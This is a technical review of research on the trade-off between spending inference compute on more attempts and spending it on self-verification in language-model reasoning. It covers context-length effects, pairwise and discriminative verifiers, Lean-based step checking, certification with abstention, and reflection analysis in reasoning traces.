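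Dip and colleagues conclude that developers should tune the first limit before adding a check. They also tried an intermediate limit of 6,144 tokens, which gave 68.0% accuracy. Accuracy was still rising at 8,192 tokens, where 23% of attempts ran out, so a higher limit might have done better. They did not try a check after the 8,192-token attempt, but the results for completed attempts suggest that it would add little on these two mathematics tests. A check would have more to fix on harder problems, where a model's completed attempts are still often wrong.

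### The cost of a longer context

The text that a check adds to the context can lower accuracy later, even when the token limit is far away. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of this text, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short version. On GSM8K, 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Claude 3.5's by 6, but raised Gemini's by 6.

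Newer models still lose accuracy on long inputs, but the size of the loss depends on the task. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most declined at a roughly constant rate with each doubling of length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and reasoning models declined less than others. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 points on questions about documents between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

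In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.5's accuracy on visual puzzles fell only from 44.2% to 42.0% when unrelated puzzles lengthened the prompt from 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. This drop could be due to chance. The model could ignore the extra puzzles, whereas in the document test it had to find facts in the long text.

The length of a single check alone lowers accuracy only slightly. If the 10.4-point loss is spread evenly over the two doublings from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, adding a 500-token check to a 32,000-token context lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points. Adding a hundred such checks would lower it by about 7 points.

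A long context may also make the model check its work less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning traces and had the model write them again. With extra text in the prompt, 46% of the rewritten traces ended their reasoning within those 64 tokens, compared with 21% without it. They also contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check. The traces were the same up to the cut, so the extra text must have caused the difference.

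### Errors that stay in view

The content of the earlier text can matter more than its length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

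To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, regardless of the starting total. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Very large models without reasoning traces were almost perfect with an error-free history, so length alone barely affected them, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

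Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning traces did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their traces did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the system removed old traces from the context. Either fact, or the models' training with reinforcement learning, might explain the result.

Reasoning protects a model less when the error is in a previous attempt at the same problem, which is what a reviewer sees. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and told the model to verify each before writing its own. They tested 11 reasoning models on problems that were neither trivial nor impossible for them. On one set of AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B was right 51.9% of the time with no earlier solution in the prompt and 17.5% with one wrong solution. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 66.3% to 43.8%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at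 most about 6 points on any of four competition sets with one wrong solution.

Every draft was wrong, so these figures are fix rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, reviewing the draft fixed 17.5% of the wrong answers, while discarding it and starting again would have fixed about 52%. The comparison only approximates self-review, because the drafts came from a small group of open models and not always from the model being tested.

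Identifying a draft as wrong doesn't fully solve this. Accuracy still fell on most tests when the prompt stated that the draft was incorrect. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at responses in which the model had itself correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. In a number puzzle, new solutions were more similar in structure to the wrong draft than independent attempts were. A model can therefore find the error and still follow much of the same reasoning.

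Sinha and colleagues told models to confirm the previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. If each number takes 10 tokens to add, re-adding the history at every turn takes about 50,000 tokens over 100 turns and 200,000 over 200. The checks helped Gemma3 models in early turns, but used up the context window sooner and led to a sharper collapse later. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check.

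### Reviewing in a fresh context

A system can avoid some of this by starting a new session for the review and showing the model only the finished work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this approach on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the pieces. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

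The fresh session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be chance. Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) had reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, 28.6% to 24.6%. The gap shrank after Song excluded one run in the original session because its records might not have been unedited model output. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a fresh session.

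Additional reviews by the same model did not reliably help. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review in the original session lowered the share of reported errors that were real from 26.2% to 21.0%. *More Rounds, More Noise* found that one round was also best when the reviews ran in fresh sessions.

Changing the reviewer looks more promising than changing the context. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song matched the number of reviews across conditions but not the number of tokens.

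*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared self-review with review by a model from another family. Self-review rejected 35% of correct answers. Only 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% for the other model.

The flip rate for self-review was nonetheless low, because the model kept its right answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections and changed to a wrong one after the other 3. The flip rate can therefore be low even when the reviewer is poor. A model that followed the reviews more readily would have changed more right answers to wrong ones.

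### Summarizing or discarding earlier reasoning

Deleting old text frees space and can also remove errors. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and shorter histories worked better. Their task is unusually well suited to this method because each total depends only on the previous one and the new number.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, applied a similar idea to mathematical reasoning. Their method, Delethink, lets the model write 8,000 tokens, then deletes everything except the question, the first 100 tokens and roughly the last 4,000. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens before the next deletion. With four deletions, it can write 24,000 tokens without having much more than 8,000 in its context at once.

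They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with the same model trained on uninterrupted traces of up to 24,000 tokens. Delethink matched or beat the uninterrupted version on three sets of competition problems. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, while the uninterrupted version levelled off near its training limit. A model trained with only 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 points lower than Delethink, so the later reasoning was useful even though the model could no longer see most of what came before.

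The savings depend on who is paying. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that, at an average of about 96,000 reasoning tokens, training would take 7 months on one H100 processor instead of 27. A customer paying a flat price per token would not save in the same way, because the system must send the retained text to the model again after each deletion. For a 24,000-token trace, this adds about 16,000 input tokens, which would raise the bill by about 13% if each cost a fifth as much as an output token.

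Even without special training, larger models did about as well on a science test when earlier reasoning was deleted. With 16,000 tokens in view, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 problems, against 159 with its full reasoning, and Qwen3-30B solved 138 either way. Both did worse on large crosswords, where deletion could remove words they had already found. Deletion also makes later checking harder, because a model cannot recheck a step that is no longer in view. The experiments measured final accuracy, not whether the models checked their work more or less.

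The model can instead write a summary and continue from that, but a summary can also leave out something important. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models on tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full context and by about 50% with a compressed one. Padding the context made little difference to the rate of decline. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason in rounds with a limited context, so they might learn to keep what they need for the next round.

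Discarding only the failed attempts would be better still. Cheng and colleagues had models filter their drafts, keeping only steps that seemed correct and useful. On one competition set, filtering raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with a wrong draft from 20.5% to 45.8%, still below the 58.6% it reached with no draft. Filtering at least doubled the compute needed for inference and relied on the model's own judgment of which steps were right.

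They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it rejected a draft. On the AIME set described above, its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but on the following year's set it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model made worse use of correct drafts.

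## Experiments that divide a budget between more attempts and checks on them

When a system samples several answers to a problem, it can use its remaining tokens to sample more or to check the ones it has. Sampling more raises the chance that at least one answer is right, but the system still has to pick out a right answer, which checking helps it do.

Suppose each attempt is independently right 20% of the time. Four attempts include a right answer 59% of the time, and checking can't raise accuracy above that. Sixteen attempts include one 97% of the time. A majority vote can use the extra attempts if the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer will then usually be the most common. If 30% of attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote tends to pick that answer, and more attempts make this more likely, but a good check could still pick out the right one.

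### The price of a check, measured in attempts

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put both uses of the budget on one scale. Let $S$ be the number of solutions, $V$ the number of checks on each, and $\lambda$ the length of a check relative to a solution. If the same model writes both, the computation, in units of one solution, is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, one solution checked 32 times costs $1 + 2 \times 32 = 65$, as much as 65 unchecked solutions.

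Earlier comparisons had often given verification and voting the same number of solutions, which hides the compute used for checking. Singhi and colleagues found that a generative verifier with 32 checks per solution matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But each checked solution took 65 units of compute, against one for an unchecked solution, so the verifier's total was about 16 times as high.

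In a comparison at equal computation, Llama-3.1-8B solved 128 problems from MATH up to 256 times each. A copy of the model, trained on reviews that GPT-4o had written with access to the reference solutions, checked each solution up to 32 times. The system returned the solution with the highest average score. Even with the best mix of solutions and checks, this method needed 8 times as much computation to match voting. With 128 times as much computation, it beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

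The pattern held for other models and tests, though the multiples varied widely. In the table, a trained checker was trained on GPT-4o's reviews, and a prompted checker is the solving model with instructions to verify.

| Model, checker and test | Computation to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
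| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting did better at low budgets because adding solutions still improved it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it levelled off at around 128 solutions. Beyond that, more attempts add almost nothing, so even an inefficient check is a better use of the computation. Hard problems gained most from verification. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained checker's accuracy was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms (a 30% relative gain would raise 40% to 52%).

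Even where checks are worthwhile, part of any increase in the budget should go to drawing more solutions. Singhi and colleagues found that for Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the computation budget. With ten times the computation, the system should therefore draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. The best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of checks per solution for the other two models they analyzed.

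The formula leaves out prompt tokens, although each check has to read the problem and the solution. If an input token is priced at a fifth of an output token, reading the solution adds about 10% to the price of a check with $\lambda = 2$, so the omission slightly favors verification. The values of $\lambda$ also come from the output limits (2,048 tokens for a trained check, 1,024 for a solution) rather than actual output lengths. Checks that usually stopped well short of their limit would have used less compute than the formula assumes. The formula also leaves out the compute used to train the checker.

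A better checker lowers the break-even point. The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B matched the accuracy of the prompted version with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained to reason at length, needed the smallest multiple to beat voting. This comparison is only suggestive, because QwQ-32B was evaluated on a different test from most of the others.

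### When the right answer is rare

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested verification with a budget far larger than in ordinary use. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each promising one 50 times. In every check it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. If the highest-scoring solutions were nearly tied but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs. In a version that used less compute, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did the checking. The table shows the number of problems solved, including results on two parts of LiveBench, a general benchmark.

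| Test (number of problems) | One answer | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | 200 solutions, Pro checks | 200 solutions, Flash checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 | 456 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 | 119 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 | 84 |

The methods in these comparisons used different numbers of tokens. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure with Pro uses about 130 million output tokens per problem, or $650 at the prices of the time. A vote over 1,000 answers, each capped at 8,192 tokens, uses at most 8.2 million. However, more voting would probably not have closed the gap on AIME, where a vote over 10,000 answers, using up to 82 million tokens, did no better than a vote over 50.

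The version with Flash as the checker is a fairer test, because it cost about as much as voting over 500 answers. It beat even the 1,000-answer vote on AIME and LiveBench reasoning, matched it on LiveBench mathematics, and did slightly worse on MATH. Each result comes from a single run, and AIME had only 15 problems, so a difference of three or four problems is weak evidence. The larger lead on LiveBench reasoning is more convincing.

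On one AIME problem, voting chose the wrong answer, 1, which appeared in 124 of the 200 solutions. Only one solution gave the right answer, 601. The checks gave that solution an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.36 for the solutions that answered 1. A larger sample would not have helped the vote, since the model produced this wrong answer more than a hundred times as often as the right one.

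Zhao and colleagues found that the checker chose correctly more often as the pool of attempts grew, even though a larger pool can give it more plausible wrong solutions to reject. They measured this on problems that had at least one right solution in the pool and that voting had not already solved. They attribute the improvement to larger pools being more likely to contain a right solution that is also clearly argued, which makes it easier to verify. This is another reason to increase attempts along with checks.

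On MATH, even with 50 checks, scoring solutions one at a time solved 457 problems, three fewer than voting over the same 200 solutions. Adding the pairwise comparisons raised the total to 467.

### Comparing solutions in pairs

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on pairwise comparison. Its examples suggest why scoring solutions separately can fail. On one programming problem, the model gave 12 of 16 programs the top score of 10, including one that was too slow to pass the tests. With scores like these, the system chooses almost at random. When the model compared two programs side by side, it identified that one used a faster algorithm.

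Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 calls, so V1 runs a tournament. It first gives every solution a minimum number of comparisons, then uses the remaining calls on pairs with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because comparing a strong solution with a weak one adds little information. In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10. If the ratings differ by $d$ points, the comparison has a weight of $d/9$, or a small fixed minimum when $d$ is zero or close to it. A solution's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a solution beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9. Its score is then 6/7, or about 0.86, instead of the 0.5 it would get if both results counted equally.

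Choosing among 16 solutions by tournament instead of by separate scores raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a set of programming contest problems from 66.1% to 73.3%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's from 39.4% to 46.1%. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each of 300 real software bugs. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by separate scores resolved 28.3%, and choosing by pairwise comparison resolved 33.3%, although the model saw only the bug report and the patches and could not run any code. The gains were again largest on hard problems. On the hard problems in one programming set, GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.2% with single attempts and 63.9% with the tournament.

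These experiments match budgets by model calls, not tokens. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming when it wrote 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons, and about 33% when it wrote 32 solutions and scored each one once. By the cost formula, the first plan takes $16 + 48\lambda$ units of output and the second takes $32 + 32\lambda$. If a comparison is about as long as a score, the first plan uses fewer output tokens when a judgment is shorter than a solution and more when it is longer. The model also has to read two solutions for each comparison, but only one for each score. These differences in token use probably don't explain the whole 12-point gap, but the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be at equal tokens.

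The main comparison here was also with separate scoring. In mathematics, that is a weaker baseline than voting. The results matter most for programming, where voting is not available.

### Verifiers that output a single number

A generative verifier uses a lot of compute because it generates text. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that outputs only a score. It has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the model that wrote the solutions, and it reads only the final write-up, without the much longer reasoning trace. Writing 32 solutions to an AIME problem took about $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and scoring them all took 2% of that. By the cost formula, writing and scoring 32 solutions takes about as much compute as writing 32.6 without scoring them.

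Such a verifier takes little enough compute to run on every solution, but the system should not simply return the highest-scoring one. Suppose that five solutions to the crepe-paper problem give 70, each with a score of 0.6, and a sixth gives 300, with a score of 0.9. Best-of-N returns 300. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer, so 70 wins by 3.0 to 0.9. The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 solutions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

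| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Best-of-N did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests, as it did earlier when small models chose among eight of their own samples. Weighted voting did better than plain voting on all four tests and needed almost no extra computation. Each gain is small, and on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the 2.2-point gain is less than one problem. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than any single figure. The results also suggest why some verification results were poor. Singhi's system, like ordinary best-of-N, ignored how many solutions agreed, even though it had already generated them.

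Montgomery and colleagues also tested a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, and this time both verifiers took account of agreement between solutions. The generative verifier used $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ operations to check 32 solutions once each, 1.5 times as many as writing them took. It did best with two checks per solution. With that setting, the short-output verifier still did better at every budget below $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, about enough to write 35 solutions without checking them, but the generative verifier did better at larger budgets.

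This is one of the more complete comparisons because its totals include the solutions, the checks and the input that the verifiers read, though not the computation needed to train the verifiers. The totals are measured in operations, which suits a mix of large and small models better than a raw token count. The difference was larger in running time. On one H100 processor, writing 32 solutions took about 24 minutes, scoring them took under 2 seconds, and writing two checks on each took 57 minutes. The scoring is not self-verification in the strict sense, because a separate model learned to do it from marked solutions. A developer without such training data would have to choose between voting and a model's written checks.

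### Checking steps with a proof checker

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks important steps while the model is still reasoning, instead of waiting for a finished solution as the systems above do, so the model can abandon a mistake before building on it. The model sends a step to a second model, which translates it into the formal language of Lean. The system translates the result back into English, and the solving model checks whether the meaning has changed. A third model then tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The system tells the solving model that the step is correct, that it is incorrect, or that neither proof succeeded, and the solving model continues from there.

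One solution with HERMES's checks usually beat a vote over five ordinary solutions. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 50.0% with a single ordinary solution, 60.0% with the vote and 70.0% with HERMES. o3-mini scored 63.3%, 70.0% and 86.7% in the same three settings. The differences were small on the easier MATH-500, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 97.6% with the vote and 98.4% with HERMES.

The AIME figures are noisy. Over five repeated runs, o3-mini's five-sample vote averaged 64.7%, compared with 70.0% in the single run, and picking the best of five with a reward model (a trained scorer) averaged 72.0%, compared with 83.3%. A gap of 10 points in one run of 30 problems is weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive that HERMES scored higher than the vote for all three models on all four tests.

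Ospanov and colleagues report that HERMES used about as many reasoning tokens as a single ordinary solution and between a quarter and a sixth as many as best-of-five. These counts exclude tokens from the translator and the prover, which can each make up to four attempts at a step. A separate estimate of total computation includes both and is still close to that of a single solution. This estimate is more plausible for a very large model such as DeepSeek than for Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the translator and the prover are individually. With Qwen3-8B, choosing among 20 or more ordinary solutions eventually outperformed HERMES, but this method used about 28 times as many tokens.

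Lean almost never accepts a false proof, but a language model translates each step into Lean, and the translation may not match the original. The reliability of the check therefore depends on the translation. Human reviewers judged 86% of a sample of translated steps faithful to the original on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. The prover found a proof for 87% and 76% of steps, respectively, and often failed on geometry, for which Lean's library has relatively little material.

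### Declining to answer

A system can also use a check to decide whether to answer. Its coverage is the share of problems it answers, and coverage multiplied by precision gives its accuracy. A stricter check usually raises precision and lowers coverage, so either number alone can make a system look good.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either certifies an answer or declines to give one. One model answers the question, a second rewrites the answer as a chain of small justified steps, and further model calls judge the steps. The system can repair rejected steps a limited number of times. On 100 GPQA questions, each attempted three times, the initial answers were right 56.3% of the time. The system certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right.

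With certification, the model gave about 31 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 attempts, whereas answering everything would have given 56 right and 44 wrong. Certification is clearly worse if wrong answers carry no penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point, certification scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.65 points, not counting the extra tokens it uses.

A system can also use voting to decide when to decline a question. The certification system used an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem, about as many as eight ordinary solutions. To test whether the checks were a better use of those tokens than more attempts, Gupta and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and answered only when all eight agreed. This rule also answered 35% of questions, with a precision of 82.9%. Certification's precision was 4.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to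 +18.5, so the data are consistent with a large advantage for certification or a moderate one for voting.

Matching output tokens favors the certification system because it leaves out the 71,628 input tokens the system also used per problem. Counting input and output equally, the system used as many tokens as 19 solutions. No threshold on the 19-solution vote gave exactly 35% coverage, so that comparison is less direct. A vote over 30 solutions used 1.57 times as many total tokens as certification and did better on both measures, reaching 92.7% precision at 41% coverage when it ignored solutions without a readable answer. There is no clear evidence that certification does better when total tokens are equal.

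Coverage can be low because a system fails to process problems, not only because its checks are cautious. In the GPQA experiment, 37% of attempts ended in technical failures, mostly because a model got stuck in its loop of calls. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 problems that finished without a technical failure ended because the system could not put the proof into the required form, before any judge saw it. In such cases the system returns no answer, as it does when it finds an error, but it has used no tokens on checking.

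The value of declining to answer also depends on how accurate the model already is. On 100 problems from MATH-500, the same models' first answers were right 96.7% of the time. Certification raised precision to 98.5% but left 13.3% of attempts unanswered. Most of the withheld answers must have been right, since only 3.3% of the first answers were wrong.

### Right answers and valid reasoning

Unlike a vote, the certification system returns a chain of reasoning that a person can inspect. That could justify using it even without a gain in precision, but only if the chains are sound. Gupta and colleagues had outside models audit the 105 certified GPQA chains without showing them the correct answers. The auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the chains, depending on how the study combined their verdicts, although 87.6% of the final answers were right. The auditor that reviewed every chain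 rejected the reasoning behind 25 correct answers.

These figures do not measure validity directly, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each chain and no person or proof checker decided who was right. Smaller open models accepted around nine in ten of the same chains, but they agreed on which to reject no more than would be expected by chance. The gap still shows that precision is not a substitute for valid reasoning, since a check that is good at selecting correct answers may still accept invalid arguments for them.

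A mathematical proof is judged on its reasoning, so there is no short answer to put to a vote. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider filtering proofs before they go to a human expert. Because valid proofs are rare, the filter must discard very few of them, and within that limit it should remove as many invalid ones as possible.

Nie and colleagues divide the budget for judging a proof between finding errors and checking them. One set of calls examines the whole proof and smaller parts of it for possible errors. Another set judges separately whether each reported error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Another way to use more computation is to have a model judge each proof many times and count the votes to reject it. The gains from this soon level off, because more votes give a more precise estimate of how often the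 model rejects the proof but don't change that rate.

On research-level proofs, with at most 5% of valid proofs lost, filtering by 16 votes from GPT-OSS-120B removed 35.9% of the invalid proofs, and the two-stage method removed 58.0%. The two-stage method also led at every token budget tested on these proofs, counting input and output tokens from all stages. Both percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the rejection thresholds were chosen on the test data.

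If one proof in 20 is valid, an expert would have to read about 14 proofs for each valid one after the vote-based filter, and about 9 after the two-stage filter. Nie and colleagues also ran their method, with stronger models, on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found errors in all 11, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision, so a check of the conclusions alone would have missed these errors.

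## What reasoning traces show about how often checks change the answer

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher decided when a check would run, but reasoning models also check their work unprompted. Researchers mostly study this in open models because they need the full trace and sometimes the model's internal activations.

### Finding answers and checks in a trace

Traces don't mark where a check begins, so researchers need a rule for finding checks. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the problem and the numbered lines of a trace, and had it list every line that stated a candidate answer. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. For the crepe-paper problem, a trace might give 300, then 70, then 70 again. Kang and colleagues call the text between two candidates a reflection, so this trace has one corrective reflection and one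 confirmatory one. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 extracted candidates. *Know When to Stop* (2026) finds candidates with simpler text patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a value.

Tracking final answers misses checks on intermediate steps. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to label every step of a trace. GPT-5 identified reflective steps, where the model comments on its own reasoning, and labeled each as either rechecking an earlier result or rethinking the strategy. It also marked whether each recheck exposed an error. A human expert independently labeled 1,000 of the reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. GPT-5 identified 47 of the 54 rechecks that the expert marked as exposing an error.

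Searching for words like "wait" is the easiest method but much less reliable. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a search for four such phrases with a larger model's judgment of where each reflection started. The two methods agreed on 87.3% of 28,413 steps, but a rule that never flagged a reflection would have agreed with the larger model on 82.7%. The search found only 59.0% of the starts that the larger model identified, and 64.8% of the steps it flagged were starts. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) blocked dozens of these words and found that models could still check their work without them.

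Researchers can also cut a trace short and make the model answer, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the likely answer from the model's activations. Both methods can reveal an answer before the model writes it. However, a forced answer may be a guess that the model would have later rejected.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models, fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

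The results behind these averages differ greatly between tests. The table averages the paper's figures over the eight models. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AMC is the easier of the two. Olympiad Bench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Test | Accuracy of first answer (%) | Accuracy of final answer (%) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 9,701 | 2,782 |
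| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 11,061 | 2,703 |
| AMC | 88.5 | 89.0 | 5,687 | 2,649 |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2 | 75.1 | 6,348 | 2,883 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 2,289 | 2,063 |

On every test, the models used between 2,000 and 2,900 tokens after their first answer. These tokens raised scores by about 6 points on Olympiad Bench, or one point per 480 tokens, and all eight models improved. On AIME 2024, they raised scores by about half a point, or one point per 4,800 tokens.

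Some of the larger gains may come from errors in extracting answers from the traces. If the extractor garbles a correct first answer, the program marks it wrong, and the trace appears to contain a correction. This is more likely on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500, where answers can be formulas, than on AIME, where every answer is a whole number. Since 6% of extracted candidates are wrong, the effect could be as large as some of the measured gains.

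Long and colleagues found a similar pattern in checks on intermediate results. Across four models and four mathematics tests, about a third of steps were reflective, and often more. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks confirmed the earlier result. The share that confirmed it may differ for other problems or labeling methods. When they built a library of 10,000 rechecks from other competition problems, they labeled about 30% as necessary, at least twice the share of corrective rechecks in the trace analysis.

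Models seem to check more on easier benchmarks, where they need it less. In Long and colleagues' data, all four models had the highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, which is easier than AIME. Six of Kang and colleagues' eight models also gave more candidate answers on MATH-500 than on either AIME set. Yan and colleagues found the opposite within a single benchmark, GSM8K. On problems that an 8B model usually failed, 37.5% of its steps were reflective, compared with 25.8% on problems it usually solved.

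Both findings can be true, because a model may check more when it is unsure even though a long derivation on a hard test makes checking a smaller share of the trace. In the table, the text after the first answer takes up 47% of the tokens on MATH-500 and 22% on AIME 2024, but it contains fewer tokens on MATH-500.

### Checks before the first answer

Counting only the checks that follow a trace's first answer leaves out most of them. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces on AIME problems, science questions and debate topics. The models checked intermediate steps 19.1 times per trace and final answers 6.1 times.

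These earlier checks looked more useful. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the corrected version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. It was also four times as likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). But Lee and colleagues measured this only where the model had made a correction, so it doesn't show how often checks on intermediate steps change anything. A language model judged which steps were right, and if its judgments are sound, nearly two thirds of the corrected steps had been right already.

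About 80% of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Finding these errors would use tokens without improving accuracy.

### Evidence from inside the model

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues estimated when nine open models had settled on an answer internally, using seven tests that included mathematics, logic, planning and general knowledge. When the written trace and the internal signal did not match, the most common reason was that the model kept writing after the signal had stabilized. This accounted for 58% of mismatches overall and 75% for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model tested and the one with the highest share.

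Li and colleagues selected reasoning steps during which the probability of the correct answer barely moved. In 314 traces with such steps, the internal answer never changed during them, which is partly true by definition. Replacing the text of those steps with other text was a better test, and it left accuracy essentially unchanged. Because the steps were selected using the probability of the correct answer, the study provides little evidence about whether models keep checking after settling on a wrong one.

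Some visible doubt is genuine. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track the internal answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the model's internal answer. On easy recall questions, the probes could detect the final answer long before it appeared in the trace, but on hard science questions the reasoning seemed genuine.

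### Why a rare correction can be worth its tokens

Checking can be worthwhile even when few checks correct an answer. At the token price used earlier, a 150-token recheck that corrects one answer in 50 and introduces no errors costs 30 cents per correction, which is too much for a trivia question but very little for an engineering calculation.

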